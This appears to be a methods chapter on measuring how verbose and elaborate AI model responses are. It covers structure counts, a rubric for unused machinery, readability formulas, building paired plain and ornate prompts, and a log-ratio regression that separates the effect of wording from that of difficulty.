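The shares describe models such as Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, and much of the irrelevant text came from the Phi-3 and Llama 3 families. They are a poor guide to 2026 models, but the categories are still useful. If ornate wording makes a response 100 words longer, the categories help distinguish explanation from repetition, although they can't show on their own whether a reader would find the extra words useful.

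The boundaries between categories are not always clear. Two annotators marked the same 50 responses, and their agreement was 0.764, where 1 means identical markings. They disagreed most about redundant text, which was often mixed in with the answer and the additional information.

*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* shows how much a response's length can diverge from other aspects of its complexity. It gave GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with and without extended thinking) 98 scientific questions, each with an expert-written report to draw on. One prompt asked for five versions of the response, for audiences from a college student to a senior researcher. The study measured length in characters, jargon as the percentage of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar English words, and information using the separate facts that GPT-4.1 identified in the text.

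Depending on the model, length rose at all four steps between levels for 77–100% of questions. Information did for only 14–43% and jargon for 5–46%, and all three did for at most 17%. This is a demanding standard, since five values in random order would rise four times in a row only 0.8% of the time. But the measures also moved the wrong way at single steps. When GPT-5.1 went from the fourth level to the fifth, length rose for 98% of questions, but jargon rose for only 28%.

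Jargon may have fallen partly because the study measured it as a percentage, so adding everyday words to a text can lower its score even if the number of technical terms stays the same. Length is still unreliable as a general measure of complexity. Judged by length alone, GPT-5.1's last step made nearly every response more complex, even though most of the responses had a smaller share of unfamiliar words.

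### Structure

Structure is the visible organisation of a response. A script can count it from the formatting marks in the raw text.

| Feature | Counting rule |
|---|---|
| Headings | Lines formatted as titles, including a bold line that stands alone |
| Sections | Blocks of text under a heading; a response without headings has one section |
| List items | Bullets and numbered items at every level |
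| Nesting depth | 0 without a list, 1 for a flat list, 2 for a list inside a list, and so on |
| Tables | Number of tables, with the number of cells recorded separately |

Longer responses have more room for headings and lists, so it helps to report each count both as a raw total and per 100 words. For example, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) reports that in programs by OpenAI's o3 model at high reasoning effort, functions per 100 lines fell from 11.4 on easy tasks to 4.8 on hard ones. The rate also fell for Kimi-k1.6 and DeepSeek-R1.

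A longer program can have more structure in total but less per line, so a drop in functions per 100 lines on harder tasks does not by itself show that those tasks led to less structure. For example, a nine-line program with one function has 11 functions per 100 lines, while a 63-line program with three functions has fewer than five.

### A rubric for machinery

To score the machinery in a response, the rater lists every piece of it, then marks whether each piece was used to reach the answer.

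| Type | What to list | Mark as used if | Example of an unused item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalism introduced | Notation, definitions and formal systems that the prompt did not contain | A later step relies on it | A set *S* that the response defines and never mentions again |
| Frameworks and concepts named | Theorems, theories and named methods | The response applies it to the problem | A theorem named after the calculation is finished |
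| Abstractions in code | Classes, helper functions, interfaces and settings | The program needs it to produce the requested result | A setting for file types that nobody asked about |
| Tools called | Searches, code runs and file reads | Its result contributes to the answer | A web search whose results play no part in the answer |

A good test of whether an item is needed is to delete it and see whether the rest still leads to the answer. Terms that the response repeats from the prompt don't count. The score has two parts, the total number of items and the number unused.

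Both numbers are necessary because a response can use items it doesn't need. For example, a response might prove that there are 10 ways to pick 2 people from 5 by setting up a formal theory of sets, and every definition might contribute to the proof. The response would have no unused items but would still be far too elaborate. A high total on an easy problem is a sign of this, especially when a simpler correct response to the same problem has a much lower total.

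### Over-engineered code

The deletion test is more objective for code, because a program can be run again after part of it is removed. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that AI agents' patches (sets of changes to existing code) are consistently longer than reference patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. They argue that this makes the patches hard for people to check. The length comparison doesn't measure how much of the extra length was unnecessary.

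In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested how much of each patch was needed in 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They split each patch into blocks, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If a test failed, they counted the block as needed.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. On average, 88.7% of the blocks of code in the models' patches were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in the developers' patches. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, 58% of the extra edits were code.

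The comparison with developers depends on how "necessary" is defined. Goel and colleagues also tried a broader definition, which counts a block as necessary if removing it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. Under that definition, the models went from 2.3 percentage points ahead of developers to 4.5 points behind. The study therefore leaves open whether models or developers write leaner code, but it does show that patch size is a poor measure of unnecessary code.

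Removing one block at a time also misses over-engineering whose parts depend on each other. If a program defines a general class and a single special case of it, removing either may break the program, so both count as needed even if one short function could replace them. Comparing a patch with a known minimal fix avoids this problem. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) made this comparison for bug repairs and found that GPT-5.5 at high effort passed 82.3% of the tasks, but its excess changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

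Few tasks come with a known minimal solution, but automatic measures can still compare two programs that solve the same task. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared ways of dividing programming work among several model roles, such as planner and critic. It measured the complexity of the resulting code with RADON, a free program for analysing Python code. Two arrangements could pass equally often while one produced code that was 50–130% more complex on every measure. Task difficulty can't explain this gap, because the tasks were the same.

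*SlopCodeBench* (2026) uses a measure closer to padding. It defines verbosity as the share of lines that match one of 137 rules for wasteful code or duplicate other lines. It separately scores the build-up of branching logic in already complex functions, because a program can have one problem without the other.

### Checking a model judge against people

Applying the machinery rubric by hand to thousands of responses would take too long, so most testers will want a language model to do it. They first need to compare its scores with human scores on a sample of the responses.

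Lei and colleagues did this for a simpler judgement, whether text contains explicit reasoning. They drew 600 outputs, 100 from each of six benchmarks, and had five people label them independently. The people and the judge saw only the question and the text before the final answer. They didn't know which model had written the text or whether its answer was correct. The judge also had to quote the passage that supported its label, so anyone could check its decision.

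GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels 98.8% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 96.7% of the time. But 198 of the 600 outputs contained no text before the answer and automatically counted as agreement. On the other 402, agreement was about 98.2% for GPT-5.5 and 95.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are still very high, but deciding whether a named theorem contributed to an answer is probably harder than spotting a step of reasoning.

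Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If 95% of items in a sample are "used", a judge that marks everything as used will be right 95% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 label the purpose of 10,000 steps in coding runs. The two models agreed on 84.4% of the detailed labels, with a kappa of 0.69. On the simpler question of whether a step was debugging, they agreed 89.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.55. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50% in the first case and 76% in the second. No person checked the labels, so the models could have made the same mistakes.

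In a test of whether a prompt's wording changes the response, the most dangerous measurement error is one that differs between plain and ornate prompts. For example, a judge that mistakes formal vocabulary for machinery will give higher scores to responses in formal language. If ornate prompts lead to more formal responses, the test would show an effect of wording on machinery where none exists, even if the judge's overall agreement with people was high.

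The human-scored sample should therefore contain equal numbers of responses to plain and ornate prompts, and the tester should compare the judge's average error in the two groups. Showing the judge the plain version of the question for both groups also helps. At least two people should score every response in the sample, since their agreement indicates how much agreement to expect from the judge.

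### Readability formulas

Readability formulas estimate how many years of schooling a person needs to follow a text. Two of the best known are the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the Gunning fog index:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Gunning fog = 0.4 × [(words ÷ sentences) + 100 × (complex words ÷ words)]

A complex word is, roughly, one with three or more syllables. Both formulas use only the length of sentences and words, so they ignore meaning. Shuffling the words within each sentence would make a text unreadable without changing either score. "The answer is 10" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.7 and a fog index of 1.6. "The cardinality is 10" has a grade of 9.6 and a fog index of 11.6. Changing one word adds about nine years of schooling to the Flesch-Kincaid grade and ten to the fog index, although both sentences give the same answer.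 The formulas are meant for longer passages, where a single word matters much less.

*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* leaves Flesch-Kincaid scores out of its main results because earlier research found them unreliable as a measure of complexity. The scores are still useful for checking whether a model adapts its style to the prompt. If ornate wording in the prompt raises the response's grade level but doesn't change its length, structure or machinery, the model has changed only its style.

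### A worked example

Suppose a model gives this response to "How many ways can I pick 2 people from 5?"

> **Solution**
>
> This is a combinatorics problem.
>
> - The binomial coefficient is 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10.
> - Pascal's triangle also contains this number.
>
> There are 10 ways to pick the pair. I hope that helps!

Combinatorics is the mathematics of counting. A binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose a group of a given size, and Pascal's triangle is a table of these coefficients. In the scores below, numbers count as words but mathematical symbols do not. Character counts include spaces but not formatting marks or line breaks. The last four rows exclude the heading, and the readability scores count each list item as a sentence.

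| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Characters | 181 |
| Words | 32 |
| Tokens | About 45 by the usual rules of thumb; the exact number depends on the tokenizer |
| Reasoning trace | Missing, unless the provider supplies the trace or a count |
| Headings, sections | 1, 1 |
| List items, nesting depth | 2, 1 |
| Tables | 0 |
| Formalism introduced | 1: binomial coefficient (used) |
| Frameworks and concepts named | 2: combinatorics, Pascal's triangle (both unused) |
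| Code abstractions, tool calls | 0, 0 |
| Content by number of words | Minimal answer 8, explanation 8, additional information 11, conversational 4 |
| Unfamiliar words | At least 3 of 31: combinatorics, binomial, coefficient |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 5.1 |
| Gunning fog | 7.6 |

The response is short, but two of its three pieces of machinery contribute nothing to the answer. Removing the polite ending, "I hope that helps!", would raise its Flesch-Kincaid grade to 6.3 without changing the mathematics.

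The binomial coefficient is a borderline case. The table lists it as used because the response computes it to get 10, but the arithmetic would work without the name. Two careful raters could easily disagree, so the scoring instructions should settle such cases in advance. One workable rule is to count a named concept as used whenever the response calculates its value and relies on the result.

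## Writing the same problem in plain and ornate wording

To find out whether wording alone changes a response, a tester needs *paired prompts*, which pose the same problem in different wording. The tester chooses problems with known answers and known difficulty, writes each one in plain and in ornate wording, and checks that both versions ask for the same thing and sound like something a person would type. The tester then adds control versions to separate the effect of ornate style from the effects of changes that come with it, such as a longer prompt. Checking that the versions are equivalent is the hardest part, because a small change in wording can change the problem, and two versions with the same answer can still differ in how hard they are for a model.

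### Crossing wording with difficulty

Because hard tasks usually come in hard language, a test has to add the rarer combinations: easy problems in ornate wording and hard problems in plain wording. That takes four prompts:

| | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (answer: 10) | How many ways can I pick 2 people from 5? | Determine the cardinality of the family of two-element subsets of a five-element set. |
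| Hard (answer: 115,975) | How many ways can I split 10 people into groups? Any number of groups of any size is fine, even one big one, and it doesn't matter which group is which. | Determine the cardinality of the family of partitions of a ten-element set. |

Comparing the two prompts in a row gives the wording ratio at one level of difficulty. Comparing the two in a column gives the *difficulty ratio*, the response size on the harder task divided by the response size on the easier one when both are worded the same way.

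The easy problem takes one multiplication and one division. The hard ornate prompt asks for the number of partitions of a ten-element set, where a *partition* divides the set into non-empty groups that don't overlap and together contain every element. One way to count partitions is the Bell triangle, a table of numbers whose first row is 1. Each later row starts with the last number of the row above, and every other entry is the sum of the entry to its left and the entry above that one. The first four rows are 1; 1, 2; 2, 3, 5; and 5, 7, 10, 15. The last number in row *n* is the number of partitions of an *n*-element set. Row 10 ends in 115,975, which takes 45 additions to reach. There may be shorter methods, but the difference between two operations and 45 is large enough for a first test.

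The hard plain prompt needs its second sentence. Without it, a reader might assume that there must be at least two groups, which gives 115,974, or treat the groups as numbered teams, which gives more than 100 million. Dropping "ten-element set" from the ornate prompt would also change the problem, because the partitions of the *number* 10 are the ways to write it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order, and there are only 42.

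Picking a pair and dividing a whole group are also different kinds of task, so a model might write more about the second for reasons other than difficulty. The tester can vary the difficulty while keeping the kind of task the same by adding an easy grouping problem in both wordings, such as splitting 3 people into groups, which can be done in 5 ways.

### Controls for length, rewording and vocabulary

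The ornate easy prompt differs from the plain one in several ways at once. It has 85 characters instead of 41, uses technical vocabulary, nests one phrase inside another, and gives a command instead of asking a question. Any of these could make a response longer. Three extra versions help to separate them:

| Control | Example | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording as long as the ornate one | I've got 5 people here and I need to pick 2 of them. How many ways are there to do it? | Longer prompts get longer responses |
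| Second plain paraphrase | If I choose 2 people out of 5, how many different pairs could I get? | Any change of words shifts the response |
| Ornate vocabulary without extra clauses | How many two-element subsets does a five-element set have? | Only the complicated sentence structure matters |

The long plain version has 86 characters. If it gets the same short response as the original plain prompt while the ornate prompt gets a long one, prompt length is not the cause of the longer response. The second paraphrase shows how much responses change when the wording changes but the register doesn't. If responses to the two plain versions differ as much as responses to the plain and ornate versions do, the model is sensitive to rewording in general, which is a different fault from reacting to scholarly language.

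The third control keeps the technical terms in a short question. If the responses to it are as long as those to the full ornate prompt, the terms alone are enough to cause the effect. If they are shorter, the cause could be the nested phrases or the word "Determine", which may sound like an exam question that expects a derivation. The prompt "Determine how many ways I can pick 2 people from 5" tests that word alone.

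In the hard pair, the plain prompt is longer than the ornate one, at 31 words against 12, because everyday language has to spell out what "partition" means. If longer prompts led to longer responses, the wording ratio would be too high on the easy problem and too low on the hard one, and ornate wording would seem to matter only for easy problems. To prevent this, the ornate prompt can spell out the same conditions, also in 31 words: "Determine the cardinality of the family of partitions of a ten-element set into non-empty, pairwise disjoint, unlabelled blocks, where the number of blocks is arbitrary and a single block is admissible."

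An easy way to lengthen a plain prompt is to add an irrelevant sentence. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) does this when generating training problems. In a question about how long a fog bank takes to cover a city, the system added that the fog was "creeping over the rooftops slowly". The answer stays the same, but the model now has to work out that the sentence is irrelevant, which may lengthen its reasoning. A length control should instead spread the extra words over things the question already contains.

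Ending every prompt with "Reply with only the number" would make the visible answers nearly identical and hide the padding the test is meant to find.

### Who should write the two versions

Language models can write thousands of pairs cheaply, but they make mistakes. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 rewrite 30 hard mathematical brainteasers, originally written as stories, in the style of a mathematics competition. They checked the rewrites manually and found that 24 were equivalent to the originals. The other 6 had small omissions, such as a missing constraint, which they corrected by hand.

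Smaller models are less reliable at rewriting problems. Röpke and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, move school arithmetic problems to a new setting while keeping the quantities and the reasoning. GPT-5 mini judged 22.2% of the resulting problems and answers invalid. It judged 43.7% invalid when the rewriting also included irrelevant sentences and changes to the mathematics. Models from 2026 probably make fewer such errors, but a tester still needs to check a sample.

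**Rules** avoid these errors, but they can change less of the wording. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) uses a script to rename a variable everywhere it occurs in a problem. The new version is equivalent by construction, but its register barely changes. Computer algebra has the same limit. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) used it to edit formulas and prove the results equivalent. All 20 records they checked by hand were correct, but the method left the prose around the formulas untouched.

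Rules can do more for problems that a script generates. A person writes one plain and one ornate template with blanks for the numbers and checks that both state the same problem, and the script then fills them in. This produces hundreds of pairs from one check. But all the pairs share the same contrast in wording, so a quirk of one template could account for the whole result, and it is safer to write several pairs of templates.

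People can write natural prompts in any register, but they are slow, and each writer has habits of style. A tester can also look for problems that already exist in two versions. Habibullah and colleagues found 754 pairs of olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages. On inspection, 85–90% were genuine duplicates. They also found problems reprinted in the same language, including a set of 125 whose copies were reworded. Such pairs don't reflect any one writer's idea of plain or ornate language. But nobody controlled how the versions differ, and olympiad booklets rarely contain casual questions, so these pairs are more useful for measuring sensitivity to rewording in general than for comparing registers.

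Having a model draft both versions and a person correct them works well in practice. The same writer should produce both, because model-written text is recognisable. If a person writes the plain prompts and a model writes the ornate ones, a difference in responses could be due to authorship. Habibullah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on short sequences of text to distinguish model-written rewrites from the original problems. Given one of each, it would rank the model-written one as more model-like about 88% of the time. They also advise benchmark builders to keep a subset that no generator has written or edited, which can be done for paired prompts too.

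Naturalness needs a separate check, since two prompts can be equivalent even if nobody would write one of them. "Ascertain the multiplicity of dyads extractable from a quintet of persons" restates the easy problem, but a model may react to its strangeness instead of its formality. Readers should see one version at a time and judge whether a person might send it, and in what setting. The plain version should sound like a chat message, and the ornate one like a textbook or an exam.

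### Checking that both versions ask for the same thing

The first check is whether both versions have the same answer, but different problems can also share an answer. There are 10 ways to pick either 2 or 3 people from 5, so a rewrite that changed "two-element" to "three-element" would pass. Changing 5 people to 6 exposes the error, because 6 people form 15 pairs but 20 trios. For both versions of the hard problem, a reader can list a small case by hand. Three people can be grouped in 5 ways, with all three together (1 way), all three alone (1 way), or two together and one alone (3 ways). A reader who gets 4 from the plain version has probably excluded the group of all three.

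The second check compares the meaning of the two versions. The criteria that *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare English with formal mathematics also work well here. Both versions must have the same quantities, conditions, logical structure, kind of object and target. A missing or extra condition fails the check.

Automatic similarity scores cannot replace this comparison. Habibullah and colleagues studied MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which a search model must find the document that states the same mathematics problem as a query. At its hardest level, the correct document is heavily reworded and competes with near-misses, which are small edits of the query that change the problem. Existing search models almost never ranked the correct document first. The near-misses share most of the query's words, so they look more similar to it than the correct document does.

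Language models can judge meaning better than that, but one judge's approval is weak evidence that a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Habibullah and colleagues followed the benchmark's procedure to create their own training pairs, using Qwen3-32B as both writer and judge. It kept 95.8% of what it had written. A model from another company then judged the rewrites that were supposed to be equivalent and accepted only 86% of them. The two judges therefore disagreed on about one in seven approved rewrites, though these rates don't establish which judge was right.

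The paper's main experiment suggests a further danger, that a lead on the benchmark can overstate how much better a model is at finding real duplicates. Two search models learned from the same number of examples, one from pairs written with the benchmark's own prompt and the other from pairs verified by computer algebra. The first led by 45.33 percentage points on the benchmark's easiest level but by only 9.74 points on real olympiad duplicates in two languages, where both did worse than the same model without this training. Half to two thirds of the benchmark lead came from training on model-written rewrites of any kind.

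A model can therefore appear to recognise equivalence when it has partly learned what model-written rewrites look like. The experiment tested search models, so it is only indirect evidence about judges. A tester can guard against the same shortcut by adding near-misses to the judge's sample, written in the same style as the true pairs, and counting how many the judge rejects. For the four prompts here, good near-misses would be choosing a captain and a deputy from 5 people, splitting 10 people into exactly two groups, and finding the partitions of the number 10.

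#### What a formal proof adds

Zhou and colleagues use Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In their pipeline, Qwen3-Max rewrites a problem, and a second model translates the rewrite into a formal statement. A third model then searches for a proof of the answer, and Lean accepts or rejects it. Human auditors checked 600 retained rewrites and found every problem valid and every answer correct. Three earlier rewriting methods that did not use proofs had correct answers for only 80–87% of their rewrites of MATH problems.

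However, the proof covers only the answer to the new problem and does not show that the new problem is equivalent to the old one. Most of the published examples have new numbers and a new answer. In one, the original task is to find where *f*(*x*) = 3*x* − 8 equals its inverse, and the rewrite changes the function to 5*x* − 12. Lean also does not verify that the formal statement matches the English. Zhou and colleagues check this by asking Qwen3-Max three times whether the two are consistent, and they reject the rewrite unless all three answers are yes. They state that this check is a filter and not a proof.

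A tester could adapt the method to paired prompts by translating the plain and ornate versions into Lean separately and proving that both define the same number. The translations would still need checking. Keeping only the pairs with a completed proof would likely remove many hard problems and tend to leave those with easy proofs. Zhou and colleagues retained 92.2% of the problems they sampled at the easiest level of MATH, 33.7% at the hardest, and none of 30 problems from AIME 2025, a difficult American competition.

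### When rewording changes the difficulty for the model

The most serious threat to this method is that two prompts can be mathematically equivalent but differ in difficulty for a model. The model may fail to translate the ornate terms, or it may find the ornate version easier because a technical term helps it recall a known result. If it writes more for one wording, it may be responding to the extra work rather than the register.

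Hao and colleagues provide the largest set of relevant comparisons. They made two kinds of variant from 1,051 Putnam Competition problems set between 1938 and 2024. *Surface renames* change only the names of variables and parameters, so the answer stays the same. A radius *r* might become "radius", an unrelated word such as "monument", a misleading term such as "perimeterlength", or a random string of letters.

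*Kernel variants* are new problems that share a solution method with the original, rather than rewordings of it. For example, one original problem concerns a buoy with two cones, while its variant has one cone and a different rule about which surfaces to paint. This changes the best ratio of height to radius from about 0.89 to about 1.55. Only the plan of the solution stays the same: write the surface and volume as formulas, eliminate a variable, differentiate, check the endpoints and return the ratio.

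Checking that two versions of a problem are mathematically equivalent may not show that they are equally difficult, so difficulty needs a separate check. Hao and colleagues accepted a kernel variant only after five o3 judges had approved it unanimously twice in a row. DeepSeek-V4-Flash later compared the difficulty of each variant with that of its original, without knowing which was which. It labelled 537 of the 1,051 pairs unchanged in difficulty, 487 harder in the variant and 27 easier. By this judge's labels, nearly half of the variants differed in difficulty from their originals, though all had passed the equivalence check.

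Pairs labeled "unchanged" may still differ in difficulty. On those 537 pairs, average accuracy across 18 models, from GPT-4o mini to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 21.5% on the originals to 18.1% on the kernel variants. Hao and colleagues do not claim that the retained pairs are equally hard.

The surface renames are closer to a change of wording, and they had smaller effects. The accuracy of o3 was 51.5% on the original problems, 52.8% with descriptive names and 46.8% with random letters. For the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, random letters lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 47.1% on a sample of 85 problems. Renaming can therefore make a problem harder for a model without changing the mathematics, though none of these renames makes a problem more formal.

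The same data show why one run per prompt isn't enough. When the variables were renamed, the median model failed about 40% of the problems it had originally solved. Yet overall accuracy fell by only a few points, so the model must also have solved many problems it had first got wrong. Much of this change is probably due to chance, since each model attempted each version only once.

#### When formal wording makes a problem easier

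Han and colleagues' brainteaser experiment found the opposite effect. o3, DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs all solved more of the 30 puzzles when the puzzles were rewritten in competition style. The gain was small, and with 30 puzzles a single extra solution adds 3.3 percentage points. Han and colleagues conclude that such rewriting does not reliably improve accuracy. The rewriting also replaced a long story with a concise statement, so the gain may have come from removing the story rather than from the formal language.

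In one of several similar cases that Zhou and colleagues describe, the original problem says that two quadratics "differ only in their constant term", while the rewrite says that their *x*² and *x* coefficients are identical. They argue that this makes the condition clearer without making the algebra easier. But the rewrite also changes "positive numbers" to "positive integers", and one of the two unknowns changes from 4.5 to 6. The arithmetic is therefore slightly easier for a model that solves for each unknown, which shows how easily a careful reader can miss a change in difficulty.

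The hard pair in the four-prompt example may have the same problem. "Partitions of a ten-element set" is close to the textbook definition of a Bell number, so a model may recall the answer, 115,975. With the plain version, the model first has to recognise the type of problem. A shorter response to the ornate prompt could therefore be appropriate, because the ornate version may be the easier task. Adding a condition to both versions makes recall less useful. For example, if two particular people must be in different groups, the 21,147 arrangements that put them together no longer count, and the answer becomes 94,828.

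#### Measuring the change

None of these studies tested whether wording changed response length. Their accuracy results show only that a tester should measure how rewording affects difficulty instead of assuming it has no effect. The simplest way is to run both versions many times and compare how often the model is right. If it is always right in both wordings, a difference in length can't come from failed attempts, so easy problems are the best place to look for an effect of wording alone.

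A model can answer correctly every time and still need extra tokens to understand the ornate prompt. To estimate how many, a tester can ask the model in a separate run to restate the ornate problem in everyday words without solving it. Correct restatements show that the model understands the prompt, and their length shows roughly how many tokens the translation should take. If a restatement takes 30 tokens and the ornate prompt adds 600 tokens to the response, translation probably doesn't explain most of the increase.

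If the model is more accurate on one wording of a problem than on the other, the tester should label the pair and keep it in the data. Removing these pairs would drop the problems on which wording has the strongest effect and make the model look steadier than it is. The tester can report results with and without them. If the ornate version was harder for the model, the tester should avoid calling the response's extra length "padding".

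### A checklist for accepting a pair

1. **Answer.** Two people solve the two versions independently and get the same known answer.
2. **Other numbers.** The answers still match when the numbers change, including one case small enough to list by hand.
3. **Conditions.** Each condition in one version has a counterpart in the other, and neither version contains a hint or assumption that the other lacks.
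4. **Form of the answer.** Both versions ask for the same thing, such as a number, a proof or a yes.
5. **Judges.** Two judges from different companies accept the pair, and both have rejected nearly all of the planted near-misses. A person has checked a sample of their decisions.
6. **Naturalness.** Readers who see only one version believe that a person might write it, and they place it in the intended register.
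7. **Authorship.** The same person, model or set of rules wrote both versions.
8. **Length.** The tester has recorded the length of both prompts and written a control for any large difference.
9. **Difficulty for the model.** Repeated runs show similar accuracy in both wordings, or the pair carries a label that says which version was harder.

If a pair fails any of the first four checks, its two versions are different problems, and the tester should rewrite or drop the pair. The tester can often fix failures on the later checks with a new draft, an extra control or a label.

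## Analysing the pairs: separating wording from difficulty

Running a set of accepted pairs at two levels of difficulty gives a tester four groups of response lengths. The tester then estimates how much of the variation in length comes from wording and how much from difficulty, and checks that neither estimate is just noise.

### Ratios and logarithms

This table shows invented values for the typical length, in tokens, of one model's responses to a set of easy problems and a set of hard ones.

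| | Plain | Ornate | Wording ratio (ornate ÷ plain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 | 240 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 480 | 720 | 1.5 |
| **Difficulty ratio** (hard ÷ easy) | 4 | 3 | |

Ornate wording adds 120 tokens on easy problems and 240 on hard ones, but as a ratio its effect is larger on easy problems. Ratios are usually better because 120 extra tokens double a short reply but add little to a reply of 5,000. They can mislead if ornate wording only adds a fixed block of text, such as a 100-token preamble, because the ratio then falls as problems get harder even though the model does the same thing every time. The tester should therefore also report the differences in tokens.

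The ordinary average is a poor summary of ratios. If one response doubles in length and another halves, the changes cancel out, but the average of 2.0 and 0.5 is 1.25. Their natural logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, average to 0, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the *geometric mean*, which is 1.73 for the wording ratios of 2.0 and 1.5, and 3.46 for the difficulty ratios of 4 and 3.

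Logarithms also limit the influence of very long responses, a few of which can dominate an ordinary average. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chats and generated 100 responses to each. On average, the 90th-percentile response to a prompt was 4.62 times as long as the median response, and the 99th-percentile response was 10.77 times as long.

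Taking logarithms doesn't remove every outlier. A log-normal distribution, in which log lengths follow a bell curve, fitted the lengths for only 60.3% of the prompts. A log-t distribution, which allows more extreme values, fitted 93.1%. It is therefore worth repeating the analysis with each prompt's median length to see whether a few extreme runs drive the result.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so this method suits length better than counts of tables or unused theorems, which are often zero. For these counts, a tester can compare the averages directly or use Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the expected count.

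### The regression model

A regression estimates all the effects together:

log R = item effect + βD + γW + δ(D×W) + error

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| R | Size of one response | |
| Item effect | How long responses to this particular problem tend to be | 4.79 on average, the log of 120 |
| D | Difficulty: 0 for easy, 1 for hard | |
| β (beta) | Effect of difficulty in plain wording | 1.39, the log of 4 |
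| W | Wording: 0 for plain, 1 for ornate | |
| γ (gamma) | Effect of ornate wording on easy problems | 0.69, the log of 2 |
| δ (delta) | How much the wording effect changes on hard problems | −0.29, the log of 1.5 ÷ 2 |
| Error | Variation that the other terms don't explain, including differences between runs | |

For a hard problem in ornate wording, the four values add up to 6.58, which is the log of 720.

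Under perfect proportionality, β should be above zero, and γ and δ should both be zero. However, β should be near zero for the visible answer to a question that asks only for a number. Both γ and δ need checking because ornate wording could lengthen responses to hard problems but not easy ones, which would show up only in δ.

Some software codes D and W as −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1. Then β and γ become averages over both levels of the other variable, 1.24 and 0.55 in the example, while δ stays the same. γ could then be zero even if the wording lengthens responses to easy problems and shortens responses to hard ones, so a write-up should state the coding and give the wording ratio at each difficulty level.

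The item effect needs some care. Within a pair it cancels, because both versions pose the same problem:

log(R ornate ÷ R plain) = γ + δD + error

This doesn't help in estimating the effect of difficulty, because each problem is either easy or hard. If the regression gives every problem its own freely estimated effect, those effects absorb the difference between easy and hard, and the software can't estimate β. The usual solution is a *mixed model*, which treats the item effects as random draws from one distribution. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends related mixed models for benchmark scores. With generated problems, a tester can instead produce the same template at 4 steps and at 32 and treat the two as one item, so that the item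 effect cancels for difficulty too.

### Comparing the two effects

In the example, the average log wording ratio is 0.55 and the average log difficulty ratio is 1.24. Ornate wording therefore adds about 44% as much log length as the step from easy to hard.

This share depends on how far apart the difficulty levels are. If the tester had chosen harder problems and found an average difficulty ratio of 12 instead of 3.46, the share would be 22%, even though the model reacted to wording as before. Shares from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same difficulty levels. The share is also unstable when the difficulty ratio is close to 1, because the divisor is then close to zero.

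When the problems have a built-in number of steps, it is better to express the wording effect as an equivalent increase in steps. Suppose the easy problems have 4 steps and the hard ones 32, which is three doublings. The wording effect then equals 0.44 × 3, or about 1.3 doublings, so ornate wording lengthens a response as much as multiplying the number of steps by 2.5. This figure doesn't depend on which two levels the tester picked, provided that each doubling of the steps multiplies length by the same factor. The tester needs at least three levels of difficulty to check that.

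### Repeated runs and the resampling baseline

A single response gives a poor estimate of a prompt's typical response length. If the log length of responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.37 across runs, two runs of the same prompt will typically differ in length by a factor of about 1.5. A tester who runs each version once and gets a response to the ornate version 1.5 times as long as the response to the plain one has therefore learned very little about the effect of wording.

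The *resampling baseline* measures this variation. The tester can run each prompt ten times and randomly split the ten plain runs into two groups of five. The ratio between the two groups' lengths shows how much length varies when the prompt stays the same. The wording ratio, which compares five plain runs with five ornate runs, is equally noisy, so wording ratios must differ clearly from baseline ratios across the whole set of problems to show that wording affects length.

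The baseline matters most for claims that ignore direction, such as "rewording changed length by 30% on average". Random increases and decreases cancel out in an average log ratio, but not when the tester averages the size of the changes.

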